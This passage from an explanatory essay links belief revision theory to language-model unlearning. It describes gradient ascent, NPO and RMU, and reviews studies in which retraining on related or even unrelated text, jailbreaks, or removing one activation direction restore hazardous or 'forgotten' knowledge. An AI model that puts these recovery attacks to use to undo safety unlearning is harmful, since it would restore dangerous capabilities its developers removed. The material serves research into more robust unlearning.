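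Booth and Meyer's proposal, restrained revision, works like natural revision but also breaks ties in favour of the new information. It handles both animals correctly. It does less well in an example from Darwiche and Pearl, in which a detective believes that exactly one of John and Mary committed a murder. The detective then gets persuasive evidence against John, and later against Mary. Under restrained revision, the detective concludes that John is innocent. Under lexicographic revision, the detective concludes that both did it, which Darwiche and Pearl find more sensible. Restrained revision doesn't help the scholar either. Her ranking has no ties, so restrained and natural revision give her the same order, and Shakespeare returns when the car disappears. Booth and Meyer conclude that the right method depends on the context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports wide disagreement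 about the many proposed reorderings.

### Changing only the strength of a belief

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's ranking functions record how far apart worlds are, as well as their order. A ranking function κ gives each world a whole number, like the scholar's ranks from 0 to 3, except that the gaps between the numbers matter. The rank κ(A) of a statement A is the lowest rank of any world where A is true. A person believes A if κ(¬A) is above 0. The value of κ(¬A) equals A's entrenchment and measures how firmly the person believes A.

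The scholar starts out believing q with firmness 2. To make her believe a statement A with firmness n, Spohn's update rule changes the rank of each world w as follows:

- If A is true in w, the new rank is κ(w) − κ(A).
- If A is false in w, the new rank is κ(w) − κ(¬A) + n.

Suppose she comes to believe not-q with firmness 1. Here A is not-q, so κ(A) is 2 and κ(¬A) is 0. The ranks of the two worlds without Shakespeare fall from 2 and 3 to 0 and 1, while those of the two worlds with him rise from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2. The table shows this result alongside several smaller and larger changes, each calculated from the starting ranks.

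| World | Start: believes q, firmness 2 | Believes q, firmness 1 | Undecided about q | Believes not-q, firmness 1 | Believes not-q, firmness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car there, Shakespeare | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Car gone, Shakespeare | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Car there, someone else | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car gone, someone else | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first change, from firmness 2 to firmness 1, leaves her beliefs the same but makes her belief in q easier to overturn. This is an example of improvement, an operation Konieczny and Pino Pérez proposed in 2008 that makes an unbelieved statement (here, not-q) more plausible without necessarily making it a belief. A second step of the same size leaves her undecided, and a third makes her believe not-q.

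AGM contraction produces the undecided column. In Spohn's system, giving up a belief moves it to the undecided point on a scale from firm belief to firm disbelief, and the scholar can return to the first column from any other by accepting q with firmness 2. This makes AGM contraction closer to reweighting than to erasing.

Numerical ranks also fix the problem with the car. In every column, a world without the car ranks one point worse than the matching world with it, so the scholar's view of Shakespeare doesn't change when she learns that the car is gone. Natural revision lost this independence between the car and the play because it moved one world without moving its match.

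Firmness is a measure of depth. If a newly found manuscript counts as two points of evidence for Shakespeare, a scholar who believed not-q with firmness 1 would return to believing q, but one who believed it with firmness 3 would still believe not-q. Researchers measure something similar in a relearning test when they count the training steps needed for an unwanted habit to return.

Other operators rank a belief against a second belief instead of using numbers. John Cantwell's raising and lowering move a belief up or down to the level of a chosen reference belief. If the scholar lowers q to the level of p, she gets the column with firmness 1. Eduardo Fermé and Hans Rott's revision by comparison takes instructions of the form "accept this at least as firmly as that". Such instructions suit people, who can often say which of two beliefs they would give up first but can rarely put a number on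 a belief.

### Protected beliefs

Ordinary AGM revision always accepts the news, and ordinary contraction can remove anything except a logical truth. Some operators are more restrictive. In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, a person rejects any news that contradicts their core beliefs and accepts other news without giving up any of those beliefs. Shielded contraction applies the same idea to giving up beliefs. The person has a list of statements they are willing to retract, and a request to give up anything else changes nothing. If Shakespeare's authorship is not on the scholar's list, no article can make her doubt it. Giving an infinite rank to every world in which Shakespeare is not the author would have much the same effect in Spohn's system.

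A developer would understandably want this kind of protection for a model's courtesy. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) would like a model to accept any change its developers trust, even to a central belief, because central mistakes may also need correcting. They would also like it to resist someone who fine-tunes it to remove its safeguards. Shielding, as logicians define it, cannot do both, because it protects a belief, whether true or mistaken, regardless of who wants to change it.

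### Norms and preferences

Changing a legal code, which Alchourrón and Makinson studied in 1981, raises the same problem as the database about the swan. Suppose a town's bylaws ban vehicles from the park and define bicycles as vehicles. If the council wants to allow bicycles, it can change either the ban or the definition. It could also keep both rules and add a new one that takes priority over them. Similarly, when two valid norms conflict in a case, judges set one aside for that case but leave it in the code. Repealing a rule resembles erasing what a model has learned, while giving another rule priority over it resembles reweighting.

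Norms differ from beliefs in ways that the original theory cannot represent. One difference is that a change to a norm takes effect from a particular date. A council can abolish a parking fine from today or from last January, and in the second case it may owe refunds. A belief set has no dates, so Governatori and Rotolo added an explicit representation of time to their 2010 model of legislative change to handle retroactive laws.

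The theory also needs an added assumption to handle preferences. Someone might think a polite reply at least as good as a blunt one, and a blunt reply at least as good as an insult. If preferences are transitive, it follows that a polite reply is at least as good as an insult. But transitivity is not a law of the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not" that the standard AGM examples use, so whoever applies the theory has to add it. They also have to protect it from being given up. Otherwise, a person who gives up the conclusion could keep both original preferences and drop transitivity instead.

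The theory of ranks fits values better than the theory of removal does, since people who change their values often keep the old ones. A frank person who learns tact still cares about honesty but gives more weight to other people's feelings when the two conflict. A correction to the rude model could work the same way, by raising courtesy above wit while leaving the model able to be witty. The analogy is loose, because Spohn's numbers rank worlds by plausibility, a preference ranks them by goodness, and a model's probabilities rank replies by how likely the model is to write them.

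### How far the theory describes a neural network

Aravanis tries to apply the theory literally to small networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. Each combination of inputs counts as a possible world, and the network's belief set leaves open the worlds for which it outputs 1. In one example, a network with three inputs learned to output 1 only when at least two of them were 1. At first it output 1 for all eight combinations, which corresponds to believing only logical truths. It then stopped outputting 1 for 000, next for 001, and finally for 010 and 100, which raised its accuracy from 50% to 62.5%, then to 75%, then to 100%.

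Aravanis proves that every step of such a training run is equivalent to a lexicographic revision followed by a contraction of a matching kind, as long as, in effect, the output for any combination of inputs changes at most once during the run. Nothing guarantees this, but Aravanis reports that practical networks often behave this way and gives a second example, a network that learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 30 images of 100 black or white pixels each. There are about 10³⁰ possible images of that size, so nobody could check the condition for all of them.

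The theorem supports the analogy less than it first seems to. Aravanis works out the sentences for each revision and contraction from the network's outputs before and after the step, so the theorem describes training after the fact and does not predict it. Aravanis also stipulates the initial ranking of worlds in the proof instead of deriving it from the weights. For correction, the bigger problem is that this kind of belief set records only outputs. A network that had lost a behavior would have the same belief set as one that had merely stopped displaying it, even if the second would resume the behavior after a few training steps.

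Hase and colleagues question whether a language model has beliefs to revise. It may be more like a simulator of many people, each with their own beliefs, in which case it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Or it may be more like a database, which need not be consistent. Even if a model does have beliefs, a few steps of training on a new sentence closely resemble ordinary training to predict text, so there is little reason to expect the model to rationally revise everything related to the sentence. It is also not obvious where a model's confidence lies. It can express 80% confidence by giving an answer a probability of 80% or by writing "I am 80% sure", and an edit may change one without the other.

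Hase and colleagues acknowledge replies to some of this. Post-training, they note, rewards truthful and consistent answers, and *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Hase and colleagues, 2024) takes this to be enough for a model to have beliefs of its own. They also mention evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources than unreliable ones during fine-tuning, which would be a rudimentary form of rational revision.

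Hase and colleagues trained a small model, with 83 million parameters, on artificial sentences about 100,000 facts, and it memorised more than 90% of the facts. Some facts made others likely. For instance, where a person studied affected what job they probably had. The researchers then edited individual facts by fine-tuning and compared the model's answers with those of an ideal reasoner that used probability theory. The model always gave the new answer when asked about the edited fact. But when the edit should have changed the answer to a related question about the same person, the model was right only 1% of the time. After one edit to a woman's education, her most likely occupation should have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make the change. The researchers acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

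This looks like a very shallow revision, in which one sentence moved to the front and the sentences that depended on it did not move. If values behave the same way, training a model to say it values courtesy might have little effect on its advice about a difficult colleague.

*AGM-Bench* tests seven language models directly against six AGM postulates for revision and the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, using 2,400 artificial reasoning problems in which new information may contradict what came before. All seven models usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent, but they regularly changed more than they needed to and gave up unrelated beliefs. With several revisions in a row, they kept information that the problem had withdrawn and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single revisions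 but deteriorated faster over a series. These two models date from early 2025, so current models may do better.

In *Belief Revision: The Adaptability of Large Language Models Reasoning*, Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024) found a related trade-off among about 30 models. Models that were good at changing a conclusion when necessary often did worse on problems where the conclusion should have stayed the same. Both studies put the new information in the prompt and kept the weights fixed, so the results show how models reason with what they read and are only indirect evidence of how training affects what they have learned.

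### Which assumptions fail

AGM theory treats a belief as a sentence that a person either holds or doesn't, and an instruction to change it as another sentence. A developer instead trains a model on examples, which shifts the probabilities of many possible replies. The theory also assumes that a person believes everything that follows from their beliefs. The model that Hase and colleagues edited didn't do this even in a simple case. It learned where someone had studied but did not accept the statement that this claim was true.

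Belief revision theory also assumes that a person has one state of belief in every setting. Yet adding one sentence about being a tax accountant shifted models' answers to questions about morality and human nature. A correction may therefore hold for the assistant persona but not for another persona that the same weights can produce.

A network also does not keep unrelated matters apart. The AGM postulates do not require this either, since they allow someone who learns that one belief is false to discard all the others. Logicians have added conditions that confine a change to the relevant part of a belief set, typically by dividing the set into parts that share no vocabulary. A developer cannot divide a network in a comparable way, because each of its weights helps to store many things.

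Finally, the theory assumes that an ordering already exists. In *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of belief revision in computing, Almeida and Casals (2026) note that the theory provides little guidance on how to obtain one from users or data. They add that computing an AGM revision exactly can be infeasible for large sets of beliefs even when the ordering is known. A developer can at least measure how probable one reply is compared with another under a model, but each measurement holds for only one prompt, and the developer may not think to try the prompts that would expose a shallow correction.

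## How unlearning works and what relearning tests show

To make a model unlearn something, a developer trains it further on one or both of two sets of examples. The forget set contains text the model should forget, and the retain set contains text on which its behavior should stay the same. Training a new model from scratch on everything except the forget set is the sure way to achieve true forgetting, but it usually costs too much.

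### Three ways to unlearn

Training normally lowers a model's loss, a number that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text it is reading. Gradient ascent does the opposite with the forget set. It adjusts the weights to raise the loss, so the model becomes less and less likely to write that text. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to protect everything else. Deeb and Roger write the quantity that training minimises as

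Loss = −Loss(forget) + α × Loss(retain)

where α sets how much the retain set counts. If α is 0, only gradient ascent remains. For the rude model, the forget set might hold insulting replies and the retain set courteous ones.

Gradient ascent is meant to make a model forget a text by reversing the training that taught it. Shankar and colleagues conclude that it instead takes the model along a new path and leaves the underlying representations largely intact.

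Gradient ascent also has no natural stopping point, because a probability can always move closer to zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, show this with a simple classifier, in which an example keeps changing the weights at full strength even after the classifier has unlearned it. They then tried gradient ascent on a language model, using a benchmark from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). In this benchmark, researchers teach a model questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then try to remove what it learned about some of them. The model's performance on everything else soon dropped to zero, and it began to write gibberish.

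Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts a common method of post-training called direct preference optimization, which shows a model two replies to the same prompt and trains it to favour the one that people preferred. NPO has no preferred replies and treats every example in the forget set as a rejected one. It minimises the average, over the forget set, of

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

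Here r is the probability the model now gives to the unwanted text, divided by the probability it gave before unlearning, and β is a positive number that the developer chooses. Each example's gradient has the same direction as in gradient ascent, but NPO multiplies it by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β at 1, this factor starts at 1, falls to 0.18 once the text is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. Examples that the model has already unlearned therefore have almost no further effect on the weights. As β approaches 0, the factor stays close to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues got reasonable results when they unlearned half of the data or more, whereas earlier methods struggled to unlearn a tenth.

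Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the inside of the model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, developed it to remove dangerous knowledge, which they measured with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. RMU scrambles the activations in one layer when the model reads text like that in the forget set, and keeps them unchanged for other text. Its loss has two parts:

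- On the forget set, it is the squared distance between the activations and a fixed vector, c × u, where u is a random direction and c sets the length.
- On the retain set, it is the squared distance between the activations and those of the original model, multiplied by α.

The same paper describes a version designed to produce ignorance instead of noise. It shifts the model's activations away from those that follow the prompt "You are an expert at" some subject and towards those that follow "You are a novice at" it. But a model that plays a novice still has the expert's knowledge in its weights, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that the knowledge was gone.

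*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation* (2024) reports that RMU's forget loss fails to converge where the activations are larger than c, which makes RMU less effective in the middle and last layers. RMU is also very sensitive to keywords. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that once an RMU model detects a hazardous concept, its activations are distorted for the rest of the prompt. If a developer applied RMU to insults, the model might write nonsense whenever a user pasted in a rude email and asked for advice.

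Gradient difference and NPO change how probable the model's outputs are by adjusting whichever weights have that effect. RMU changes the activations by adjusting only a few layers. None of the three losses measures what the weights still contain, so a low loss can result from either erasing or reweighting.

### When information counts as gone

Li, Pan and colleagues reported that neither linear probes nor adversarial attacks could recover the information RMU had removed, but jailbreaks later recovered it. Failed attacks can't show that information is gone, because the next attack may succeed, so Deeb and Roger define removal without mentioning attacks.

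They take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, and call the answer Y. The weights after training are θ, and the weights after unlearning are U(θ). Unlearning has fully removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

In a hypothetical second history, the organisation was founded in 1949, the training data gives that date, and everything else is the same. Someone trains a model in each history and then makes it unlearn the founding date. The two models' weights will differ a little anyway, because training is partly random. But if the mutual information is zero, nobody can examine one of the models and do better than a coin toss at guessing which history it came from, whatever method they use, including any not yet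 invented.

A model that always avoids 1948 fails this standard, because anyone who noticed the pattern could infer the right answer. Gradient ascent can easily produce such a model, because it keeps lowering the probability of the correct answer even after that answer is no more likely than the wrong ones.

The definition applies only to answers that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Even if a model had lost the founding date, its general knowledge would still imply that the organisation isn't a million years old. The definition is also impractical to apply directly to a large model, because that would mean training many copies in both histories. Deeb and Roger instead estimate the leftover information with a relearning test.

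### Retraining on some facts and testing others

The test starts with a set of unrelated facts. The researchers make the model unlearn all of them, then split the set at random into a larger part, T, and a smaller part, V. An attacker who is given the unlearned model and T retrains the model on T, then asks it about V. Nobody can infer the facts in V from those in T, so if the model answers correctly, the answers must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

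Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and four sets of facts:

| Dataset | Content | How the model learned it | Retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
| MMLU | Exam questions on many subjects, grouped into ten categories | Pretraining | Five of the ten categories |
| WMDP-Deduped | Li, Pan and colleagues' questions, without those that overlap | Pretraining | Educational web pages |
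| Random Birthdays | Invented people and their years of birth | Fine-tuning | Categories from MMLU |

They divided each dataset into five parts of 157 questions, using four parts (628 questions) as T and one as V. They unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because a model that has lost a fact should be unable to recall it in any format. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. The main results cover only models that kept at least 95% of their accuracy on the retain set, because it is easy to remove knowledge by damaging the whole model.

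The result is a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) ÷ (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's score after retraining divided by the original model's score after the same retraining, so gains that come only from practice at multiple-choice questions don't count as recovery. For all three methods, the rate was at least 88% on the facts from pretraining, which means most of the information was still in the weights.

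The recovery rate includes lucky guesses. Suppose the original model scores 80% and the unlearned one 72%, which gives a recovery rate of 90%. With four options per question, a model that knew nothing would score about 25%, for a rate of 31%. Counting only accuracy above chance lowers the first rate to 85% and the second to about zero, so the correction matters most when recovery is low. Sampling error matters less. With 157 questions and two runs, Deeb and Roger put it at no more than about 5.5 percentage points of accuracy.

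Deeb and Roger unlearned more aggressively to test whether the retain set was forcing training to keep weights it would otherwise change. On the Years dataset, they pushed RMU until accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the dates. Retraining also often recovered the facts after gradient ascent alone, which uses no retain set. So protecting the retain set doesn't fully explain why the methods failed.

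Retraining might also miss facts that a model hides one by one instead of all together. To test this, the researchers built a model they knew was hiding facts. They taught it invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and changed only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. They used other invented birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to tell apart the people whose birthdays it should hide. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and was 82% on the others. Retraining on T quickly raised the 35% to 83%.

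A high recovery rate therefore shows that the information is still in the model. A low rate is weaker evidence that it is gone, because unlearning might hide each fact in a separate part of the network, where retraining on other facts wouldn't reach it.

### Why facts added by fine-tuning look easier to erase

The birthdays gave a different result in the main experiment. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers were below 35%, which is close to complete removal. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31% on V after retraining on T, so if the original model scored near 100%, complete removal would still give a recovery rate of up to about 31%.

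Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. Jain and colleagues had reached a similar view from experiments with fine-tuned models. Pretraining may embed a fact more thoroughly, for instance because the fact appears in many different texts. This explanation remains a guess because it rests on only one dataset of fine-tuned facts.

Researchers like to test unlearning on invented facts because they know exactly what the model has seen. But they have to add those facts by fine-tuning, so a method can do well on a benchmark like TOFU and still fail to remove what a model learned in pretraining.

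RMU again did badly in another experiment on TOFU, even with invented facts. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, scored models by how much of the correct answer they reproduced. The original model, Llama 3.2 3B, scored 90. RMU lowered this to 14 and gradient difference to 19. After retraining on a tenth of the forget set, scores on the rest rose to 88 for RMU and 45 for gradient difference. Some of that rise may be new learning, because TOFU's questions about the same author are related. But both models had the same retraining, so the difference between them must come from the unlearning methods.

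If this pattern extends to dispositions, how hard a bad habit is to remove depends on where the model learned it. A developer who accidentally fine-tuned a model on rude conversations might be able to remove most of what it learned from them. Insults learned from the web during pretraining, like the rude model's, would be harder to remove.

### Text that contains none of the answers

Deeb and Roger's attacker knows some of the forgotten facts. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that an attacker can recover forgotten knowledge with much less, including publicly available text only loosely related to the forget set. They call this benign relearning.

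In one test, researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the Harry Potter novels and related discussions, then made it unlearn the material. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". After they retrained it on excerpts that left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger", it answered "Hermione Granger" again. In a test with TOFU, they retrained an unlearned model on questions about one of an invented author's books, and it recalled the title of another. Retraining brought back the missing words more than 70% of the time when the unlearning was light, and less often when it went further. Longer retraining didn't always help. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 steps.

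Hu and colleagues also unlearned the hazardous material behind the WMDP benchmark from Zephyr 7B, then retrained the model on general text about related subjects, which they checked for direct answers to the test questions. GPT-4 graded the model's answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.9. Gradient difference reduced this to 1.1 and NPO to 1.0, and retraining raised the scores to 5.2 and 5.1. These figures are for a form of unlearning that trains only a small number of added weights, which they found easier to reverse. Part of the rise may reflect fluency rather than knowledge. The unlearned models produced garbled text, which would earn a low grade whatever knowledge the models retained, and retraining on almost any normal text might restore their ability to write sentences.

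Models unlearned with RMU regained the ability to pick the right option in a multiple-choice test, but not to complete sentences on the forgotten subject. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could have concluded that the knowledge had returned or that it had not, depending on the test.

The clearest evidence comes from an artificial experiment with first names. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise long lists of names in which "Anthony Mark" appeared as a pair, then made it unlearn the lists until it no longer produced the pair. They retrained it on the beginnings of those lists, each ending at "Anthony". The model never saw "Mark" during retraining, but it began to write "Mark" after "Anthony" again. After 17 retraining steps, it did so in all 100 tests if the original lists had contained the pair seven times, in 23 if they had contained it three times, and in none if they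 had contained it once.

According to Hu and colleagues, this happens because methods such as gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of each word given the words before it, but don't remove the association between one part of a text and another. Once the model relearns the first part, it recovers the rest through that association.

They then varied the retraining text. Lists of women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and gibberish did so in 9%. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" also did so in only 9%, against 100% for the English lists. Since both contained that name, something besides the name evidently made a difference.

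### Shared sentence patterns

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, think that the form of the new text, rather than its topic, brings unlearned content back. A benchmark called BLUR had seemed to confirm the common view that topic matters, since closely related texts restored more content than loosely related ones. But BLUR's sets of texts differed in size, so models trained for more steps on some than on others. When Yoon and colleagues gave each set the same number of steps and recorded the best result along the way, most of the advantage of related texts disappeared. For the Harry Potter material, even "Lorem ipsum", the meaningless Latin that designers use as filler, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

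In their main experiment, they made Llama 2 7B unlearn ten of the invented authors in TOFU and tested whether it could still give those authors' full names. Then they retrained it in two ways. In one, they used questions about other facts, such as birthplaces, for the same authors. In the other, they used the test's wording to ask for the full names of authors the model was supposed to remember. To compare wording, they divided the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from 1. By this measure, the same-wording questions had a similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, and the same-author questions had a similarity of 0.23.

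Training on the same-wording questions consistently restored more names than training on other facts about the same authors, whether the researchers had used gradient ascent, NPO or a third method. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, for example, the other facts restored none, while questions about other people's names restored the lost names within a few steps.

The reason seems to be that unlearning suppresses the wrong part of the sentence. Each answer in the forget set has a stock phrase, "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on both parts and found that unlearning raised it more on the stock phrase than on the name. The model had mostly lost the ability to produce the phrase that leads to the name. Training on other answers with the same phrase restored that ability, and the model produced the name again. When the researchers reworded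 the forget set in many ways before unlearning, the loss rose about equally on both parts, and after 50 steps of unlearning, this training no longer brought the names back.

That intervention is good evidence for their account of TOFU, where the questions are unusually uniform and the facts come from fine-tuning. The account explains Deeb and Roger's results less well. Yoon and colleagues note that in one of Deeb and Roger's cases, questions about subjects such as chemistry restored knowledge about business, which fits the idea that topic matters little. But Deeb and Roger unlearned plain sentences and retrained with multiple-choice questions, and the facts came back even though the retraining didn't repeat the wording that unlearning had suppressed.

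### Neurons that suppress

Yang and colleagues looked inside the network to distinguish hiding a fact from erasing it. They estimated how much each neuron (here, a single number in the model's activations) contributes to an answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation. A positive result means the neuron makes the answer more likely, and a negative one means it makes the answer less likely. Erasing a fact should weaken the positive contributions, while hiding it would leave them unchanged and add negative ones.

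Yang and colleagues applied several unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 3B, using real facts about celebrities that the model had learned in pretraining. With most methods, the negative contributions grew substantially more than the positive ones shrank. The researchers call the neurons responsible "spurious unlearning neurons".

Deeb and Roger also measured whether the model favoured the correct answer or a random wrong one at each layer. A model that had lost the fact would favour the correct answer half the time. After gradient difference, the model favoured it only about 20% of the time in layers 18 to 27. Reversing those preferences would give the correct answer about 80% of the time, so by Deeb and Roger's criterion the model still has the information.

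Yang and colleagues then retrained the models on either part of the forget set or 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies. The table shows the percentage of the remaining forgotten questions that the models answered correctly after retraining. Just after unlearning, that percentage was 0% in every case.

| Model | Method | After 10% of the forget set | After 30% of the forget set | After general instructions |
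|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Gradient difference | 48% | 55% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | NPO | 18% | 19% | 19% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RMU | 53% | 76% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Gradient difference | 28% | 43% | 23% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | NPO | 23% | 48% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | RMU | 42% | 47% | 24% |

The lower figures don't support Yang and colleagues' reading of these results as widespread recovery. The questions had three options, so guessing alone gives 33%. The scores started at 0% only because the researchers had left out the questions that the unlearned model happened to get right. Even with no knowledge left, a model whose guesses changed would rise from 0% towards 33%. The table therefore shows recovery with RMU and, on Llama, with gradient difference, but only after retraining on part of the forget set. For NPO, only the 48% on Qwen is well above chance. Training on general instructions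 produced no result above chance for these three methods.

Other evidence suggests that some methods suppress a whole subject through a single mechanism. In *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, researchers removed one direction from the activations of unlearned models without retraining them. Accuracy on the WMDP biology questions rose substantially for RMU, and 64% of the lost accuracy returned for NPO. General knowledge did not change, and removing random directions made no significant difference. These results support the claim in the title of another analysis, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*. For gradient difference, however, the researchers couldn't confirm any recovery. Since retraining does restore facts after gradient difference, that method may spread its suppression over many directions or work in some other way.

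### Changes along the dominant directions

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, describe the same fragility geometrically. A model's activations for one token (a word or part of a word) are a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for different tokens are spread much more widely in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by how much of the variation each accounts for. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first few directions accounted for the vast majority of the variation in activations on the forget set.

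The researchers measured how far unlearning moved the activations along each direction, and what fraction of that movement a relearning test reversed (the recovery ratio). If a value was 10 before unlearning, 0 after it and 9 after retraining, the recovery ratio would be 90%. Gradient ascent and the other losses they tried moved the activations mostly along the dominant directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along the dominant directions, but much less along minor ones.

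Xiao and colleagues derive both patterns from a simplified model of training in which the effects of small changes to the weights add up in a straight line. The recovery ratio for a direction is then approximately

1 − exp(−c × σ² × n)

where σ² is the variance along that direction, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose that one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the larger one, it has reversed only about 2% along the smaller one. The derivation assumes that the retraining text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set. This is plausible for facts from the same dataset but less so for unrelated text.

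They also repeated Deeb and Roger's test with RMU, two years after the original, unlearning all the facts, retraining on 80% of them and testing the other 20%:

| Facts | Original model | After RMU | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, computer security | 58% | 29% | 55% |
| WMDP, biology | 64% | 27% | 50% |
| Years | 68% | 33% | 64% |

RMU also did considerable damage here. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 65% to between 46% and 57%.

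To test their explanation, Xiao and colleagues changed an unlearning loss so that it ignored the dominant directions. After retraining, accuracy on the computer security questions was 32%, compared with 37% or 38% when the loss ignored the same number of other directions. This modest difference supports their explanation.

### How the explanations fit together

These explanations could all be right, because they address different questions. Yoon and colleagues ask which texts bring content back, Yang and colleagues ask what unlearning adds to the network, and Xiao and colleagues ask where in the space of activations the changes lie. A stock phrase repeated throughout the forget set could account for much of the variation in the activations, and a suppression that covers the whole set would have to rely on something its examples share. Yang and colleagues' table fits this too, since training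 on other questions from the same set restored much more than training on general instructions did.

These links are speculative, and nobody seems to have measured all three effects in one model. They would also lead to different repairs, since a developer who believed the first account would reword the forget set, while one who believed either of the others would change the loss.

Two further studies examine why training on unrelated material can restore erased knowledge. One possibility is that any training shifts the weights, and some facts return by chance. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tested this in small networks whose neurons encode logical clauses that researchers can identify. After erasing one clause, the researchers trained the network on unrelated ones and compared the direction in which the weights moved with the direction of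 the erasure. The weights moved almost entirely along the line of the erasure, whereas random movement would have had little in common with it, so in these networks, at least, retraining undid the erasure.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a theory of relearning for larger models. Training on one text changes the probabilities of others because they depend on the same weights. Training on a related text can therefore raise the probability of the forgotten content more than that of its alternatives, even if the text contains none of that content. The mathematics holds only for knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, so it doesn't cover the facts from pretraining that have proved hardest to remove.

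### Relearning and the Recovery postulate

Under the Recovery postulate, a person who gives up a belief and then accepts it again regains everything that went with it. Relearning looks much the same, and the example of the scholar with four possible worlds can reproduce Deeb and Roger's result exactly, with her belief about the car (p) as T and her belief about Shakespeare (q) as V. Suppose she gives up both beliefs by contracting by "p or q". AGM contraction adds the most plausible world in which neither is true, so she now regards two worlds as possible, one in which both beliefs are true and one in which both are false. When she then looks out of the window and sees her car, only the first world is left, so she believes again that Shakespeare wrote the play, although seeing the car is no evidence of who wrote it.

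The scholar regains q because the contraction left her with the conditional "if p, then q". With severe withdrawal, all four worlds would be open, and she could infer nothing about Shakespeare from seeing the car. Unlearning is unlikely to leave a model with conditionals like this linking the founding of the World Health Organization to the date of every other event in the dataset. A simpler explanation is shared suppression, in which unlearning makes the model avoid the whole set of facts and retraining on some of them ends the avoidance for all. A person in that position would have kept both beliefs, and so would not have contracted anything in AGM terms. She would only have agreed not to mention them, and would have dropped the agreement when she started talking about the car.

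In AGM theory, accepting a belief one already holds changes nothing. But in Yoon and colleagues' experiment, training the model on the names of authors it was supposed to remember all along also brought back the names it had lost.

The experiment with "Anthony Mark" comes closer to showing a leftover conditional. The unlearning removed both names from the model's output but kept the link between them, so restoring one restored the other. The strength of that link still depended on how often the model had seen the pair, unlike a conditional in logic, which needs no repetition. Recovery also guarantees that every lost belief returns, whereas retraining restores only some of the content, and too much retraining can make things worse.

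If unlearning leaves behind links to the erased knowledge, a developer can add those links to the forget set. But if unlearning only suppresses the knowledge, a longer forget set may only extend the suppression to more text.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts rather than habits. Suppose a developer makes a model unlearn insults of every kind, retrains it on insults about clumsiness, and finds that it now mocks people's appearance as well. The model may have recovered the old habit, or it may have generalised from the new insults, as a model that had never learned to insult anyone might. To tell which, the developer needs to give such a model the same retraining and compare the results. If the habit came from web text, this means pretraining a second model on filtered text.

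## Making erasure last, and what else is lost

A model can pass almost every test of unlearning and still recover the content when someone retrains it. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, raise the model's uncertainty about each token in the forget set and stop once it is uncertain enough. For a text of N tokens, their loss is

(1/N) × Σ max(0, τ × log V − H)

Here H is the entropy of the model's prediction for a token, which measures its uncertainty. V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, log V is the highest possible entropy, and τ, between 0 and 1, sets how much uncertainty is enough. Before each forgetting step, BLADE also trains briefly on the retain set to repair any damage.

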